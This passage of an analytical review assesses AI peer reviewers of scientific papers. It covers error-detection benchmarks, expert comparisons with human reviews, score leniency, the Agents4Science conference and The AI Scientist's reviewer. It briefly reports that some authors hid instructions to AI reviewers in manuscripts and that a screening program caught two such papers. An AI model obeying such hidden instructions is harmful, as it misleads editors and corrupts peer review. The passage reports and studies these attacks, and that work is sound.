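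No human reviewers read the BadScientist papers, so the experiment can't show whether people would have done better. Human reviewers do miss some fabrications. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) reports that at least 53 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, about 1% of those accepted, cited sources that do not exist, although three to five experts had reviewed each paper. That figure leaves out any papers rejected for the same fault, so it does not give the rate at which reviewers miss fake citations.

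The 82% is also the acceptance rate of a simple AI panel, and no conference has accepted fabricated papers at close to that rate. On the other hand, the experiment tested only persuasion. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* reports that some real authors have tried a more direct method, hiding instructions to AI reviewers in public manuscripts.

### Errors that authors have admitted

A paper can describe an invented experiment without any inconsistency. But many honest mistakes leave evidence in the text, such as a step in a proof that does not follow, and models have become much better at finding these.

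Son, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, built a benchmark called SPOT from 83 papers with 91 errors that the papers' authors had acknowledged. They searched withdrawn preprints and PubPeer, a website where readers point out problems in published work. They kept only errors that a reader could find without outside data or code. Of these, 32 led to retractions and 59 to corrections.

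The best of the ten models tested, o3, found 21.1% of the errors. Only 6.1% of the errors it reported were on the list, and Son and colleagues counted the rest as false alarms. Some of these could have been real errors that nobody had noticed, though case studies with specialists suggested that this was very unlikely.

The results varied greatly by type of error. In four attempts, o3 found 62.6% of the errors in equations and proofs at least once, but none of the duplicated figures. GPT-4.1, a weaker model overall, found 44.4% of the duplicated figures. Repeating the review helped somewhat, and o3 found 37.8% of all errors at least once in four attempts. But repeated runs also produce more false alarms for someone to check.

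*Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 29 of SPOT's errors, all in equations or proofs. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2% of them in a single pass and 89.7% when used within the Paper Assistant Tool (PAT). PAT divides a paper into sections, spends more computation on the difficult ones, has separate agents check each section with access to the whole paper, and combines their reports. In one case, a single pass accepted a false claim about a class of mathematical maps, while PAT constructed a counterexample that invalidated the paper's main theorem.

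Jayaram and colleagues set these results beside SPOT's original 21.1%, which makes the progress look larger than it was. The 21.1% covers every type of error, including duplicated figures, none of which o3 could find. SPOT also required a closer match between a reported error and the listed one. The comparison between PAT and a single pass is fairer, because it used the same errors and the same grading for both, and one of the researchers checked every grade.

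Newer models might also have learned about some of these errors from retraction notices in their training data, but this probably explains little of the gain. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) finds that three open-weight models without web access could rarely identify retracted articles, even prominent ones. However, PAT's last step uses Google search, which could in principle find a retraction notice.

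Jayaram and colleagues give no false alarm rate for this test. A survey of authors who tried PAT before submitting to two computer science conferences provides a rough substitute. Among respondents, 56% at STOC, a theory conference, and 65% at ICML said PAT's feedback was mostly or entirely factual. One of the most common complaints was that it marked correct proofs or arguments as incorrect.

### Errors that researchers plant

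Acknowledged errors are scarce, so most other benchmarks plant errors in sound papers. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, an account of the AI reviews at the AAAI-26 conference, also uses this method. In *FLAWS* (2025), models created 713 test cases by inserting errors that undermined a key claim. GPT-5 did best, locating the error in 39.1% of cases when it could name ten suspicious passages.

Planted errors may be easier to find than real ones. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) tested the same reviewers on both. To plant errors, they mapped how the claims and evidence in 257 conference papers depend on each other, then inserted 1,164 contradictions at varying distances from a main claim. Their own reviewer, built on Claude Sonnet 4, found more than 70% of the contradictions that directly affected a main claim, but fewer of those in minor details.

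The same system found only 16% of the real errors in withdrawn papers, or 26% if a similar criticism also counted. The reviewer from The AI Scientist found 9%, or 14% by the looser count. Part of the gap between planted and real errors comes from the subject, since the withdrawn papers were mostly in mathematics and physics, while the review systems were designed for machine learning. Some planted contradictions also stood out, as human raters judged that 17 of 50 did not fit the surrounding sentences.

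Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) ran a more recent test in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, using 15 astrophysics and 15 machine learning preprints. They planted 357 errors, from subtle to blatant, in citations, numbers, mathematics and general reasoning. Each altered copy contained up to four errors, and the reviewers also read an unaltered copy of every paper. The preprints appeared after every model's training cutoff.

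| Reviewer | Errors found, astrophysics | Errors found, machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one-sentence instruction | 12% | 11% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, detailed instructions | 37% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one-sentence instruction | 37% | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, detailed instructions | 53% | 72% |
| GPT-5.5, one-sentence instruction | 61% | 64% |
| GPT-5.5, detailed instructions | 61% | 81% |
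| Skepthical | 71% | 77% |
| Stanford Agentic Reviewer | 41% | not tested |
| OpenReviewer-8B | 1% | 2% |

Detailed instructions roughly tripled or quadrupled the number of errors that Gemini found here, though they barely helped Georgantas's reviewer tell accepted papers from rejected ones. OpenReviewer-8B, a small model trained on about 79,000 conference reviews, found almost nothing, even in machine learning papers. Training a model to write like a human reviewer evidently does not teach it to find errors.

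Skepthical, the researchers' own system, checks equations with algebra software, runs code to check numbers, and reads the cited papers. In astrophysics, it found 47% of the citation errors, while no other system found more than 27%. The coding agent Claude Code also had access to the cited papers but never opened them. However, with a shorter version of the detailed instructions, GPT-5.5 by itself found 69% of the astrophysics errors and 76% of the machine learning ones, almost the same as Skepthical.

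These detection rates measure how often a review mentioned an error, not how often it recommended rejection. BadScientist's reviewers often accepted papers after raising much more serious doubts. People also probably wrote most of the preprints. The results are encouraging about reviewers' ability to notice errors, but they do not give a false acceptance rate for AI-written papers.

### False alarms and missing information

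Zubeldia and colleagues judged fewer than 10% of most systems' criticisms of the unaltered copies to be clearly false, while about 94% of o3's reports in SPOT counted as false alarms. The difference is partly due to better models and partly due to how each study defined a false criticism. SPOT counted any report that was not on its list of errors as false, whereas Zubeldia and colleagues assessed each criticism separately and counted doubtful ones as ambiguous.

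Mathematical criticisms were much less reliable. Of those made by the stronger systems, 30% were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. Zubeldia and colleagues judged these criticisms with Skepthical's own mathematics checker, which may favour Skepthical, since a criticism that had already passed the checker would probably pass again. Other models judged most of the remaining criticisms.

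A paper can draw accurate criticisms and still deserve acceptance. Skepthical raised 106 criticisms of the 15 unaltered astrophysics papers, about seven per paper, and only 2.8% were clearly false. A conference that rejected every paper with a valid criticism might accept very few. An AI reviewer therefore also has to judge which errors matter, and tests that count detected errors do not measure how well it does this.

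Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, found that reviewers seem especially likely to miss omissions. He planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The first version of the test was too easy for current models, so he made it harder by deleting important information as well as inserting mistakes. GPT-5.5 found 71 errors, the most of any system, and the commercial service Reviewer3 found 30. Together, the systems found 93.

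All seven errors that every system missed were deletions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the details of preregistration, in which researchers record their plans before a study, and a statement that its authors had reported all their measures and exclusions. A careful reviewer should have asked about both, because without them a reader cannot tell whether the authors ran many analyses and reported only the favourable ones.

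The systems also tend to miss the same errors. Litvak reports results for eleven systems or settings, and seven of the 100 planted errors were missed by all eleven. If their misses had been independent and every error equally hard to find, the chance of all eleven missing a given error would have been about 1 in 6,500, so even one such error among the 100 would have been unlikely. Combined, the systems still found 22 more errors than GPT-5.5 alone. But they produced 3,641 comments on the ten papers, many of them presumably duplicates, and Litvak did not measure how many were wrong. He also checked only some of the planted errors by hand, so a few of the seven may not have been fair tests.

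Access to the files behind a paper can make audits much more accurate. Liu and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Luo and others that tested this on AI research systems with hidden flaws in their methods. Half of the cases were flawed, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Audits were right 53.7% of the time when they used only the manuscript and 81.5% of the time when they also used records of the research process.

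## Expert comparisons of AI reviews with human reviews

Finding known errors is only part of a reviewer's work, so researchers have also asked experts to compare whole AI reviews with human reviews of the same papers. AI reviewers look better in these comparisons than in most other tests.

### Rating one criticism at a time

The strongest result comes from ratings that Kim and colleagues collected from 45 scientists. Of the 82 papers, 73 had appeared in *Nature Communications*. The human reviews were the official ones from the journals' first round. The AI reviewers, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, read each paper as it stood before journal review. They worked as agents that could open supplementary files, run code and search the web, but the researchers blocked the publishers' sites so that the agents could not find the published paper or its reviews.

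Each AI reviewer could raise up to five criticisms per paper and had to support each one with quotations. The researchers split the human reviews into single criticisms by hand. A scientist from the paper's own subfield then rated every criticism in up to three steps:

1. Is the criticism correct and clearly stated? If not, the rating stops here.
2. Is it significant (2 points), marginally significant, like a typo (1 point), or better left out (0 points)? At 0 points, the rating stops.
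3. Is there enough evidence to support it?

The composite score is the share of a reviewer's criticisms that are correct, get the full 2 points for significance, and have enough evidence. The scientists also picked the best and worst of each paper's human reviewers.

| Reviewer | Correct | Significance of correct criticisms (0–2) | Enough evidence | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
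| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

GPT-5.2 beat the top-rated human reviewer on the composite score by a statistically significant margin. The other two models did not differ significantly from the top-rated human reviewer, and all three models beat the lowest-rated one.

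The AI reviewers were wrong more often than the top-rated human, but their correct criticisms were rated more significant. The significance column leaves out wrong criticisms, which never get a significance rating. If they count as 0, the averages are roughly 1.39 for GPT-5.2 and 1.28 for Claude, Gemini and the top-rated human. GPT-5.2's lead over the human shrinks, and the other two models no longer have one.

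The evidence column partly reflects the AI reviewers' instructions, which required them to quote the paper, its code or outside sources for every claim. Journal reviewers often just state an objection and expect the author to know what they mean.

### The limit of five criticisms

The average human review contained 8.8 criticisms, and the average AI review 4.2. Kim and colleagues regard the limit of five as a stricter bar for the AI reviewers, but it could equally have helped them, because the composite is a percentage. Suppose a human reviewer lists five major concerns and five typos, and an AI reviewer lists only the same five concerns. The human scores 50% and the AI reviewer 100%, even though the human's review contains everything in the AI's.

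The scientists gave full marks to more criticisms from the top-rated humans (544) than from GPT-5.2 (259). These totals count a criticism twice if two scientists rated it. When the scientists compared whole reviews, they judged GPT-5.2's to be at least as good as the top-rated human's in 48.6% of cases, and Claude's and Gemini's in a little over 30% each. So even the best AI reviewer did worse than the top-rated human in slightly more than half of cases, despite its higher composite score.

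Some evidence suggests that the limit of five criticisms did not inflate the percentages. Kim and colleagues later built PeerReview Bench, an automatic benchmark in which a model rates the criticisms. When they let GPT-5.4 raise up to 15 criticisms instead of five, it raised 7.4 on average instead of 3.6, and the share that received full marks rose slightly, from 93.8% to 95.5%. It also covered 42% of the best human criticisms, up from 27%. The limit may therefore have made the AI reviewers look less thorough than they could be.

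Newer versions of the models in the main study did not do better on the benchmark. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 50.5 on its combined measure of accuracy and coverage, compared with 50.9 for Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored lower than GPT-5.2 under the limit of five.

### How much the reviews overlap

Kim and colleagues count two criticisms as a match if they are the same complaint about the same part of the paper. A request for error bars in a figure and an objection to its colours would not match. By this standard, about 21% of pairs of criticisms from two AI reviewers matched, compared with about 3% of pairs from two human reviewers.

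These percentages are of pairs of criticisms, one from each review. Two AI reviews of 4.2 criticisms each form about 18 pairs, so 21% means nearly four matches. Two human reviews of 8.8 criticisms each form about 77 pairs, so 3% means two or three matches. The percentages exaggerate the difference between AI and human reviews, because longer reviews produce many more pairs that could never match. The difference is still large, since about a quarter of one human reviewer's criticisms also appear in another's review, whereas two AI reviews could share most of theirs.

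There were 65,704 pairs to compare, so GPT-5.4 did the matching. The researchers tested it on 164 pairs they had labelled themselves and corrected its results with a standard formula:

true share = (share called the same − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

GPT-5.4 detected 87.1% of the true matches and wrongly matched 3.2% of the other pairs. One of the study's analyses estimates the overlap for human reviewers at 3.4%, which implies that GPT-5.4 called about 6% of their pairs the same. More than half of those would be false alarms. The false alarm rate is based on only about three mistakes on 94 pairs. With one more mistake, the human figure would be roughly 2%, and with one fewer it would be 4.6%, while the AI figure would stay between 20% and 22%. The exact ratio is uncertain, but the AI reviewers clearly overlap more.

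Overlap is harmless when several reviewers find the same serious flaw, but it means that each extra AI reviewer adds less. One AI reviewer raised 36% of the human reviewers' criticisms that had earned full marks. Three reviewers who each found that share independently would together have raised 74%, but the three AI reviewers together raised 59%. Some of the shortfall would occur with any reviewers, because some criticisms are harder to think of than others.

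The AI reviewers often criticised the same parts of a paper as human reviewers but raised different problems. Together, the three AI reviewers covered 83% of the parts that human reviewers had criticised, but only 46% of the specific criticisms. Replacing a human panel with an AI panel would lose many good criticisms, but replacing one human reviewer with one AI reviewer would lose much less, because an AI reviewer repeats about as much of a human's review (27%) as another human does (26%).

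AI reviewers also made criticisms that no human reviewer had raised. These made up 26% of their criticisms, and the scientists judged 82% of them correct. These new criticisms received the top significance rating less often than the AI criticisms that human reviewers had also raised (58% against 64%), but 48% of them still received full marks.

### Where AI reviewers go wrong

Kim and colleagues sorted the scientists' written comments into 16 recurring weaknesses, and the five most common account for 189 of 260 complaints. The most common, with 54 complaints, is unfamiliarity with a field's customs. In one case, GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for not publishing enough detail for outsiders to reproduce the analysis. The scientist replied that CERN, the European physics laboratory, keeps such material internally and does not expect authors to publish it. GPT-5.2 was right that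 the details were missing but wrong about how much that mattered in this field.

Another 46 complaints were about demands that were too harsh or outside the paper's scope, and 37 were about reviewers saying something was missing when it was in the paper. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 objected that a paper on air pollution in China had not corrected for a known bias in climate models, but the paper described the correction over several lines and gave an equation for it. Kim and colleagues attribute such mistakes to limited memory. An agent that has opened many files summarises what it has read to make room, and details can be lost from the summary.

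The scientists also complained that the AI reviewers repeated one another (28 comments) and that reviews were vague or long-winded (24). Nine comments were about AI reviewers citing evidence that appeared after the paper did, a problem that arises only when reviewing old papers.

The scientists mostly praised the AI reviews for tedious work that people skip. They commended statistical checks in 45 comments and the reading of submitted code in 28. In a paper on modelling electrons with neural networks, GPT-5.2 compared the equations with the code and found that readers could not tell which version of the method the authors had run. The scientist rating the review called this impressive and admitted to not checking code regularly, because it takes too long.

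Reading the code matters for AI-written papers because it could reveal invented measurements like Kimi Code's. About three quarters of the papers in this study came with code. Reading code is one of an AI reviewer's clearest advantages over a human reviewer, and the AI loses that advantage when it receives only the manuscript.

### Reviews that judges preferred

Gary King and Steven Worthington of Harvard University report a more one-sided result. According to Times Higher Education, they took 134 human reviews of 124 papers from rapidPeer, a service they help run that pays academics to review colleagues' drafts before submission. They had a Claude Opus model write an equivalent review for each. They then used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to compare the two using rapidPeer's criteria, and it rated the AI review higher every time. Three former editors of leading journals compared ten randomly chosen pairs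 and preferred the AI review 87% of the time.

The service's owners would have wanted a different result. King said they had expected to find good justification for human reviewing. The human reviewers were paid and motivated to do well, so this was a harder test for the AI than a comparison with hurried volunteers would be.

If each of the three editors judged all ten pairs, 87% means that 26 of 30 judgments favored the AI review, so it must have won the majority of votes on at least eight pairs. If the editors had no real preference, eight or more wins out of ten would still happen about 5% of the time. The sample is therefore reasonable evidence that the editors preferred the AI reviews, but weak evidence of how strongly. If all 30 judgments were independent, the estimated range for the true rate would be about 70% to 95%. The real uncertainty is greater because the three judgments of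 each pair are not independent.

The gap between 100% and 87% has at least two possible explanations. The AI reviews may have been better in every pair, with the editors making an occasional mistake. Or GPT-5.5 may favour machine-written reviews, as GPT-4 favoured machine-written product descriptions. Using a judge from a different company than the reviewer rules out a preference for the judge's own text, but not for machine prose in general. Ten pairs are too few to decide between these explanations.

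PeerReview Bench suggests that AI judges can be much more generous than experts. Its AI judge gave full marks to 89% of GPT-5.2's criticisms, while the scientists in the main study gave full marks to 60%. The figures were 75% and 53% for Claude Opus 4.5, and 53% and 50% for Gemini 3.0 Pro. The samples are not identical, since the benchmark covers 78 papers and the main study 82. Even so, the gap between the AI judge and the scientists ranged from 3 to 29 points, which would distort comparisons between the models. In a separate test, however, AI judges agreed with the scientists on individual criticisms about as often as the scientists agreed with each other.

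Musgrave, a political scientist, argues in his newsletter that King and Worthington claim far more than their small sample supports. Most seriously, he says that neither the editors nor GPT-5.5 saw the papers, so they could tell which review looked more thorough but not which was right. He adds that the study lacks a placebo test to separate the reviews' style from their substance. For example, a model could rewrite each human review in its own style without changing the criticisms. If judges preferred the rewrites to the originals, style would explain at least part of the AI reviews' success.

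If Musgrave is right about the missing papers, the comparison did not measure whether the criticisms were accurate, which is where AI reviewers did worst in Kim and colleagues' study. In that study, scientists who knew the papers judged 14% to 18% of AI criticisms incorrect, compared with 8% for the top-rated human. A false claim that a paper lacks a correction looks convincing to anyone who cannot check the paper. This could partly explain why the AI reviews did so much better at Harvard, although the models and human reviewers also differed between the two studies.

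Musgrave also objects to judging reviews against a rubric. He argues that a good human reviewer finds the few things that matter, in a way that helps an editor decide, rather than listing every small fault. He developed some of his criticisms by having Claude Opus 5.5 review King and Worthington's paper, and he says the AI review confirmed and extended his own reading. He accepts that AI reviews are useful but rejects them as a substitute for human judgment.

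*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that authors and committee members at AAAI-26 preferred AI reviews to human reviews on several criteria, including technical accuracy. This is stronger evidence that the reviews are useful than that they filter papers by quality.

King and Worthington's proposals for journals would give AI reviews a more direct role in editorial decisions. An editor would receive the paper, an AI review written with the journal's official prompt, and the author's reply to that review. The editor could then request another AI review with a private prompt and, only if necessary, a human review. The private prompt is sensible because authors could otherwise keep revising until the official prompt produced no objections. But two reviews from the same model are likely to miss many of the same problems, even with different prompts. King and Worthington also warn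 that AI review could make science more uniform, and King asks whether OpenAI and Anthropic should be "deciding what's good science".

### Scores for strong and weak papers

None of these experts judged whether an AI reviewer's scores separated good papers from bad ones. Kim and colleagues asked their AI reviewers for criticisms rather than a decision, and all 82 papers had already appeared in journals. Tests of AI reviewers' scores have had less favourable results.

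Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, had 12 models review 898 papers from NeurIPS 2022, ICLR 2023 and ICLR 2025. On average, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B scored papers 1.5 to 2.4 points above the average human score, depending on the conference, while GPT-5.4 scored ICLR papers about half a point below it. Most models reported more confidence than human reviewers did, including some that gave strict scores.

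Li and colleagues also report how many papers each model scored below 8 out of 10, which roughly indicates how the models would filter. They drew the ICLR 2025 sample evenly from rejected papers and three levels of accepted ones, so about a quarter were rejections. If a model scored fewer papers below 8 than there were rejected papers, some rejected papers must have received 8 or more. The last column gives the smallest possible share of rejected papers that did.

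| Model | ICLR 2025 papers scored 8 or higher | Rejected papers scored 8 or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97% | at least 89% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 91% | at least 62% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87% | at least 47% |
| GPT-4o mini | 40% | could be none |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20% | could be none |
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | could be none |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0% | none |

With a threshold of 8, Llama would accept nearly every paper that ICLR rejected, while GPT-5.4 would reject at least 95% of those that ICLR accepted. GPT-5.4 might work well with a lower threshold. Llama's leniency is harder to fix, because the only score above 8 on the ICLR scale is 10. Most of these models are small or old, so the lenient ones in the table do not represent the best current reviewers.

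Li and colleagues conclude that models systematically overrate weaker submissions. Part of that pattern would appear even with a perfect reviewer, because papers with low human scores are often somewhat weak and also drew somewhat harsh reviewers. At NeurIPS 2014, individual opinion accounted for roughly half of the variation in single scores. If the same holds here, it accounts for a quarter of the variation in an average of three scores, and papers that three people score 2 points below average are on average only about 1.5 points below in quality. A perfect reviewer would therefore seem to overrate these papers by about half a point, and to underrate the highest-scoring ones by a similar amount.

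Averages can also hide large disagreements about individual papers. In research areas such as neuroscience, some models differed little from people on average because errors in both directions cancelled out. With most models, the gap for individual papers in these areas still ranged from about −2 to +4 points. The human scores are noisy, but noise in an average of several reviewers would not usually produce a 4-point difference.

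*Local AI pre-screening for human triple-blind peer review in health sciences* (2026) cites an analysis of about 11,000 AI reviews of 1,000 ICLR and NeurIPS papers that found AI ratings to be more positive, less variable and overconfident. Outside machine learning, AI reviewers have also tended to review biotechnology preprints more generously than people have.

Another problem is the halo effect, where one overall impression decides the scores on several separate criteria. *Just Ask the Model*, which compares AI and expert evaluations of research, cites evidence of this effect in AI scoring. If the effect is strong, a reviewer impressed by a paper's topic might also raise its score for rigour. A formula that combines five weighted sub-scores would then mostly reflect that one impression.

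AI scores did better in a company's test in biology. QED, an AI review tool, scored nearly 5,000 preprints, almost 3,000 of which journals had since published. The Scientist's *AI Assistant Tool QED Scores bioRxiv Preprint Quality* reports that higher-scoring preprints tended to appear in higher-ranking journals, though some low-scoring preprints reached prestigious journals and some high-scoring ones did not. The developers ran the validation themselves, and journal rank is a poor standard for catching errors because it depends heavily on how interesting a result is.

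### Why good criticisms can come with poor verdicts

The results conflict less than they seem to, because raising good criticisms is different from reaching the right verdict on a paper. Suppose an AI reviewer raises five correct and important criticisms of every paper. For a sound paper, the criticisms are about things like a missing control experiment or a thin discussion. For a flawed paper, four are of the same kind and the fifth is that the data cannot support the conclusion. Experts would give both reviews full marks. An editor who understood the fifth criticism would reject the flawed paper, but a rule that counted criticisms would treat the two papers alike.

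A verdict therefore depends on judging how serious each fault is, and misjudging this was the AI reviewers' most common failure in Kim and colleagues' study. The scientists in that study found AI reviewers too harsh about minor matters, whereas studies of scores mostly find them too lenient. The same model can be too harsh in its comments and too lenient in its score. In Li and colleagues' data, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave 86% of the ICLR 2025 papers at least 8 out of 10, yet most of its most frequent words appeared mainly in its lists of weaknesses. BadScientist's reviewers likewise sometimes recommended accepting papers they suspected of fabrication.

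Human reviewers can judge a paper correctly without listing all its errors. Geekweek's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?* reports a test on three medical papers with errors planted for a 2008 study. Claude Opus 5.5 found 96% of the errors, while the human reviewers in 2008 had found 27%. But nobody had told those reviewers to list every error, and many may have stopped after finding one serious enough to reject the paper.

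Studies that compare scores treat the human score or decision as correct, even though NeurIPS committees often disagreed with each other. An AI reviewer that noticed a flaw the committee had missed would be rated less accurate for it. Having experts rate each criticism separately avoids this problem, because they can accept a point that no human reviewer raised.

*Comparing LLM and human reviews of social science research* describes a proposal by Zhang and Abernethy (2025) to have models look for critical problems instead of writing full reviews, with people overseeing the results. This would be a practical way to use the models' main strength, thoroughness, and leave someone who knows the field to judge how much a problem matters.

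How far the expert ratings apply to AI-written papers is less clear, because human and AI reviewers focus on different things. Li and colleagues found that nearly all of the models criticised clarity less often than people did, and that several criticised reproducibility more often. AI-written papers are usually fluent, so paying less attention to clarity may do little harm. Relying on requests for more experimental detail is riskier, because a model can invent plausible details as easily as results. The agents in Kim and colleagues' study could check such details against the authors' code, but most of the AI reviewers in the studies of scores had only the paper.

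## Research systems and a conference with AI on both sides

Most expert comparisons of AI and human reviews have used human-written papers. In a few projects, models both wrote and reviewed the papers, and people then checked some of the results.

### Agents4Science

Agents4Science, held online on 22 October 2025, required every paper to have an AI system as its main author and allowed people as co-authors. According to *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*, the conference received 315 submissions. The organisers, from Stanford University and the company Together AI, rejected 62 incomplete ones. Three models, given the same instructions, then scored each of the other 253 from 1 to 6. A human expert then reviewed each of the 79 papers that averaged at least 4.0, and the organisers accepted 48 after weighing the AI and human reviews together.

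| AI reviewer | Average score (253 papers) | Mean distance from the human score (79 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.30 | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.0 | 1.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.23 | 2.73 |

Gemini's average score was above the threshold for human review. A paper that Gemini gave 6 points would still go on to human review if GPT-5 and Claude each gave it 3, a score in the lower half of the scale.

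Gemini reviewed one submission about generating human-like text and called it "a groundbreaking paper that is technically flawless, rigorously evaluated, and highly impactful". The human expert noticed that the analysis did not fully cover all three datasets, and suspected that the authors had either not finished the experiments or reported only the favourable results. Gemini could have found the gap from the manuscript alone.

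A reviewer's scores can be close to the human scores even if it can't tell good papers from bad ones. If the human scores had been spread evenly over 2, 3 and 4, a program that gave every paper a 3 would have had a mean distance of 0.67, smaller than GPT-5's 0.91. Conversely, Gemini's 2.73 might come from leniency alone, which a higher threshold would correct. A correlation between AI and human scores on the 79 papers would help distinguish these possibilities, but the organisers report only the distances.

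The distances limit what the average human score could have been. Each shortlisted paper's three AI scores added up to at least 12. On average, the three models scored at most 0.91, 1.09 and 2.73 points above the experts, or 4.73 in total, so the average human score was at least 2.4. Gemini, whose average distance was 2.73, could not give more than 6, so if it never scored a paper below the expert, the average human score was at most 3.3. The experts therefore probably rated the shortlisted papers at least 0.7 points below the AI panel's average. Part of that gap is probably the winner's curse, which affects any selection by noisy scores.

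The three models' scores had an average pairwise correlation of 0.48. This agreement is weak evidence of accuracy, because the AI reviewers in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* agreed with each other about as much but hardly agreed with people.

The AI reviewers caught real mistakes. In one paper, the text gave 0.0148 for a statistic that a table listed as 0.005. All three models noticed mismatches between another paper's abstract and its content, including contradictory claims about which gene best predicted a disease's course. James Zou, one of the organisers, considers AI review best at finding checkable inconsistencies like these.

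A separate program searched the web for every reference. In 142 of the 253 papers (56%), it could not match at least one reference to a real source. Some of these references may be genuine but obscure, so the 56% is not directly comparable with the 1% of accepted NeurIPS 2025 papers found to cite invented sources. Still, this simple search flagged most of the submissions without relying on a model's opinion of their quality. Another program found hidden instructions to the AI reviewers in two papers, and the organisers accepted neither.

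Authors also reported how much of the work AI had done. AI did at least 95% of the work at every stage, from hypothesis to manuscript, in 23.3% of submissions and 14.9% of accepted papers. That implies an acceptance rate of about 12% for the most automated papers and 21% for the rest. The organisers suggest that better papers tended to involve people more, but only about seven of the most automated papers were accepted, so the difference could be chance. It also nearly disappears when the threshold is lowered to more than half the work at every stage, which AI did in 56.7% of submissions and 55.3% of accepted papers.

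The conference could help measure self-preference, because many papers came from the same model families as the reviewers. OpenAI's GPT models contributed to 62.5% of accepted papers, and Gemini and Claude models to a third each. GPT-5 gave the lowest scores of the three reviewers, so any preference for GPT-written papers did not make it lenient overall. The published results do not compare each reviewer's scores for papers from its own model family with its scores for other papers. Since the organisers released the papers and reviews, other researchers could make that comparison.

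### Papers screened out before human review

Agents4Science was designed so that human experts read only the 79 papers the AI panel had passed. The largest gap in its evidence is therefore how many good papers were among the 174 the panel rejected.

The organisers turned down 31 (39%) of the 79 papers the AI panel passed. If their decisions were right, the panel passed about two weak papers for every three good ones. The share of all the good papers that the panel found is unknown, because it depends on how the experts would have judged the other 174.

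| Share of the 174 that deserved acceptance | Good papers the AI panel stopped | Share of all good papers it passed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100% |
| 5% | 9 | 84% |
| 20% | 35 | 58% |

The organisers' decisions are also not a fully independent standard, because they took the AI reviews into account.

Having experts review a small random sample of the rejected papers would have narrowed this range. If they had read 30 of the 174 without knowing that the AI panel had rejected them, and had rejected all 30, the share of good papers among the 174 would probably have been below 10%. This would have added 30 reviews to the 79 that the organisers arranged.

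### The AI Scientist's own reviewer

The AI Scientist generates research ideas, writes and runs the code for experiments, writes a paper about the results and reviews it. Its reviewer, which runs on OpenAI's o4-mini, is also the main measure of whether the system is improving. Sakana AI, the company behind the project, says the reviewer "matches human performance".

The reviewer matched the human balanced accuracy of 66% on ICLR papers from 2025 and reached 69% on papers from 2017 to 2024. Yamada and colleagues acknowledge that the model might have seen some of the older decisions during training, but the three-point difference is small enough to be due to chance.

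The test favours the reviewer because the accepted papers were final versions, revised after review, while the rejected papers were original submissions. A reviewer could do well partly by recognising revised papers. On the older papers, the reviewer's plain accuracy was 65%, the same as rejecting every paper would have achieved. The human committee reached 73%, although at a different conference.

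Yamada and colleagues tested prompts that told the AI reviewer either to accept or to reject a paper when unsure. That single instruction changed the reviewer's errors far more than its balanced accuracy.

| Reviewer | Bad papers accepted | Good papers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Standard instructions | 45% | 15% |
| Told to accept when unsure | 88% | 0% |
| Told to reject when unsure | 18% | 41% |
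| Human committee, NeurIPS 2021 | 17% | 52% |

They found no meaningful improvement from either instruction and kept the standard version. The instruction to reject barely changed balanced accuracy (73%, against 72% for the standard version), but it makes a large difference to which papers a filter accepts. If 10 of 100 submissions were good, the standard version would accept about 41 bad papers and 8 or 9 good ones, while the stricter version would accept about 16 bad papers and 6 good ones. Each figure has a margin of error of about ten points, so the stricter version might not match the human committee as closely as the table suggests.

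The project's detailed look at one paper, "Adaptive Dual-Scale Denoising", shows what the reviewer tends to miss. The paper proposed a method for generating data in which one part of a network handles overall structure and another handles detail. Its main numbers matched the experimental logs. But it named the wrong type of graphics chip, which the system had guessed, and it called a rise from 0.090 to 0.093 a 3.3% improvement on a measure where lower is better. The code also contained a mistake in a step meant to enlarge the input to the second part.

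The AI reviewer questioned the right part of the method by asking how that step affected the input, but it could not see the mistake in the code because it had only the manuscript. The team judged that finding the paper's real shortcomings took knowledge of the field, and that the reviewer identified them only partially.

### One paper at a workshop

In the project's most direct test, the team submitted three AI-written papers to human reviewers at an ICLR 2025 workshop on unexpected failures in deep learning, with the organisers' permission. The reviewers knew that some of the workshop's 43 papers were AI-written, but not which ones. They scored one of the team's papers 6, 7 and 6, which put it in the top 45% of submissions. The organisers said they would in all likelihood have accepted it if the team had not withdrawn it as planned. The other two papers did not meet the standard for acceptance.

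This is a real but limited success. The workshop accepted about 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. One success in three tries is also compatible with an underlying acceptance rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%.

People also chose which papers to submit. For the successful paper, the team picked one of 25 ideas, then one of eight experimental runs and one of 24 drafts. They looked for a suitable topic, working code and correct formatting. Yamada and colleagues point out that the system would have produced the same paper without this selection, along with many others. Someone would still have had to find it among them, and in this experiment people did that instead of the AI reviewer.

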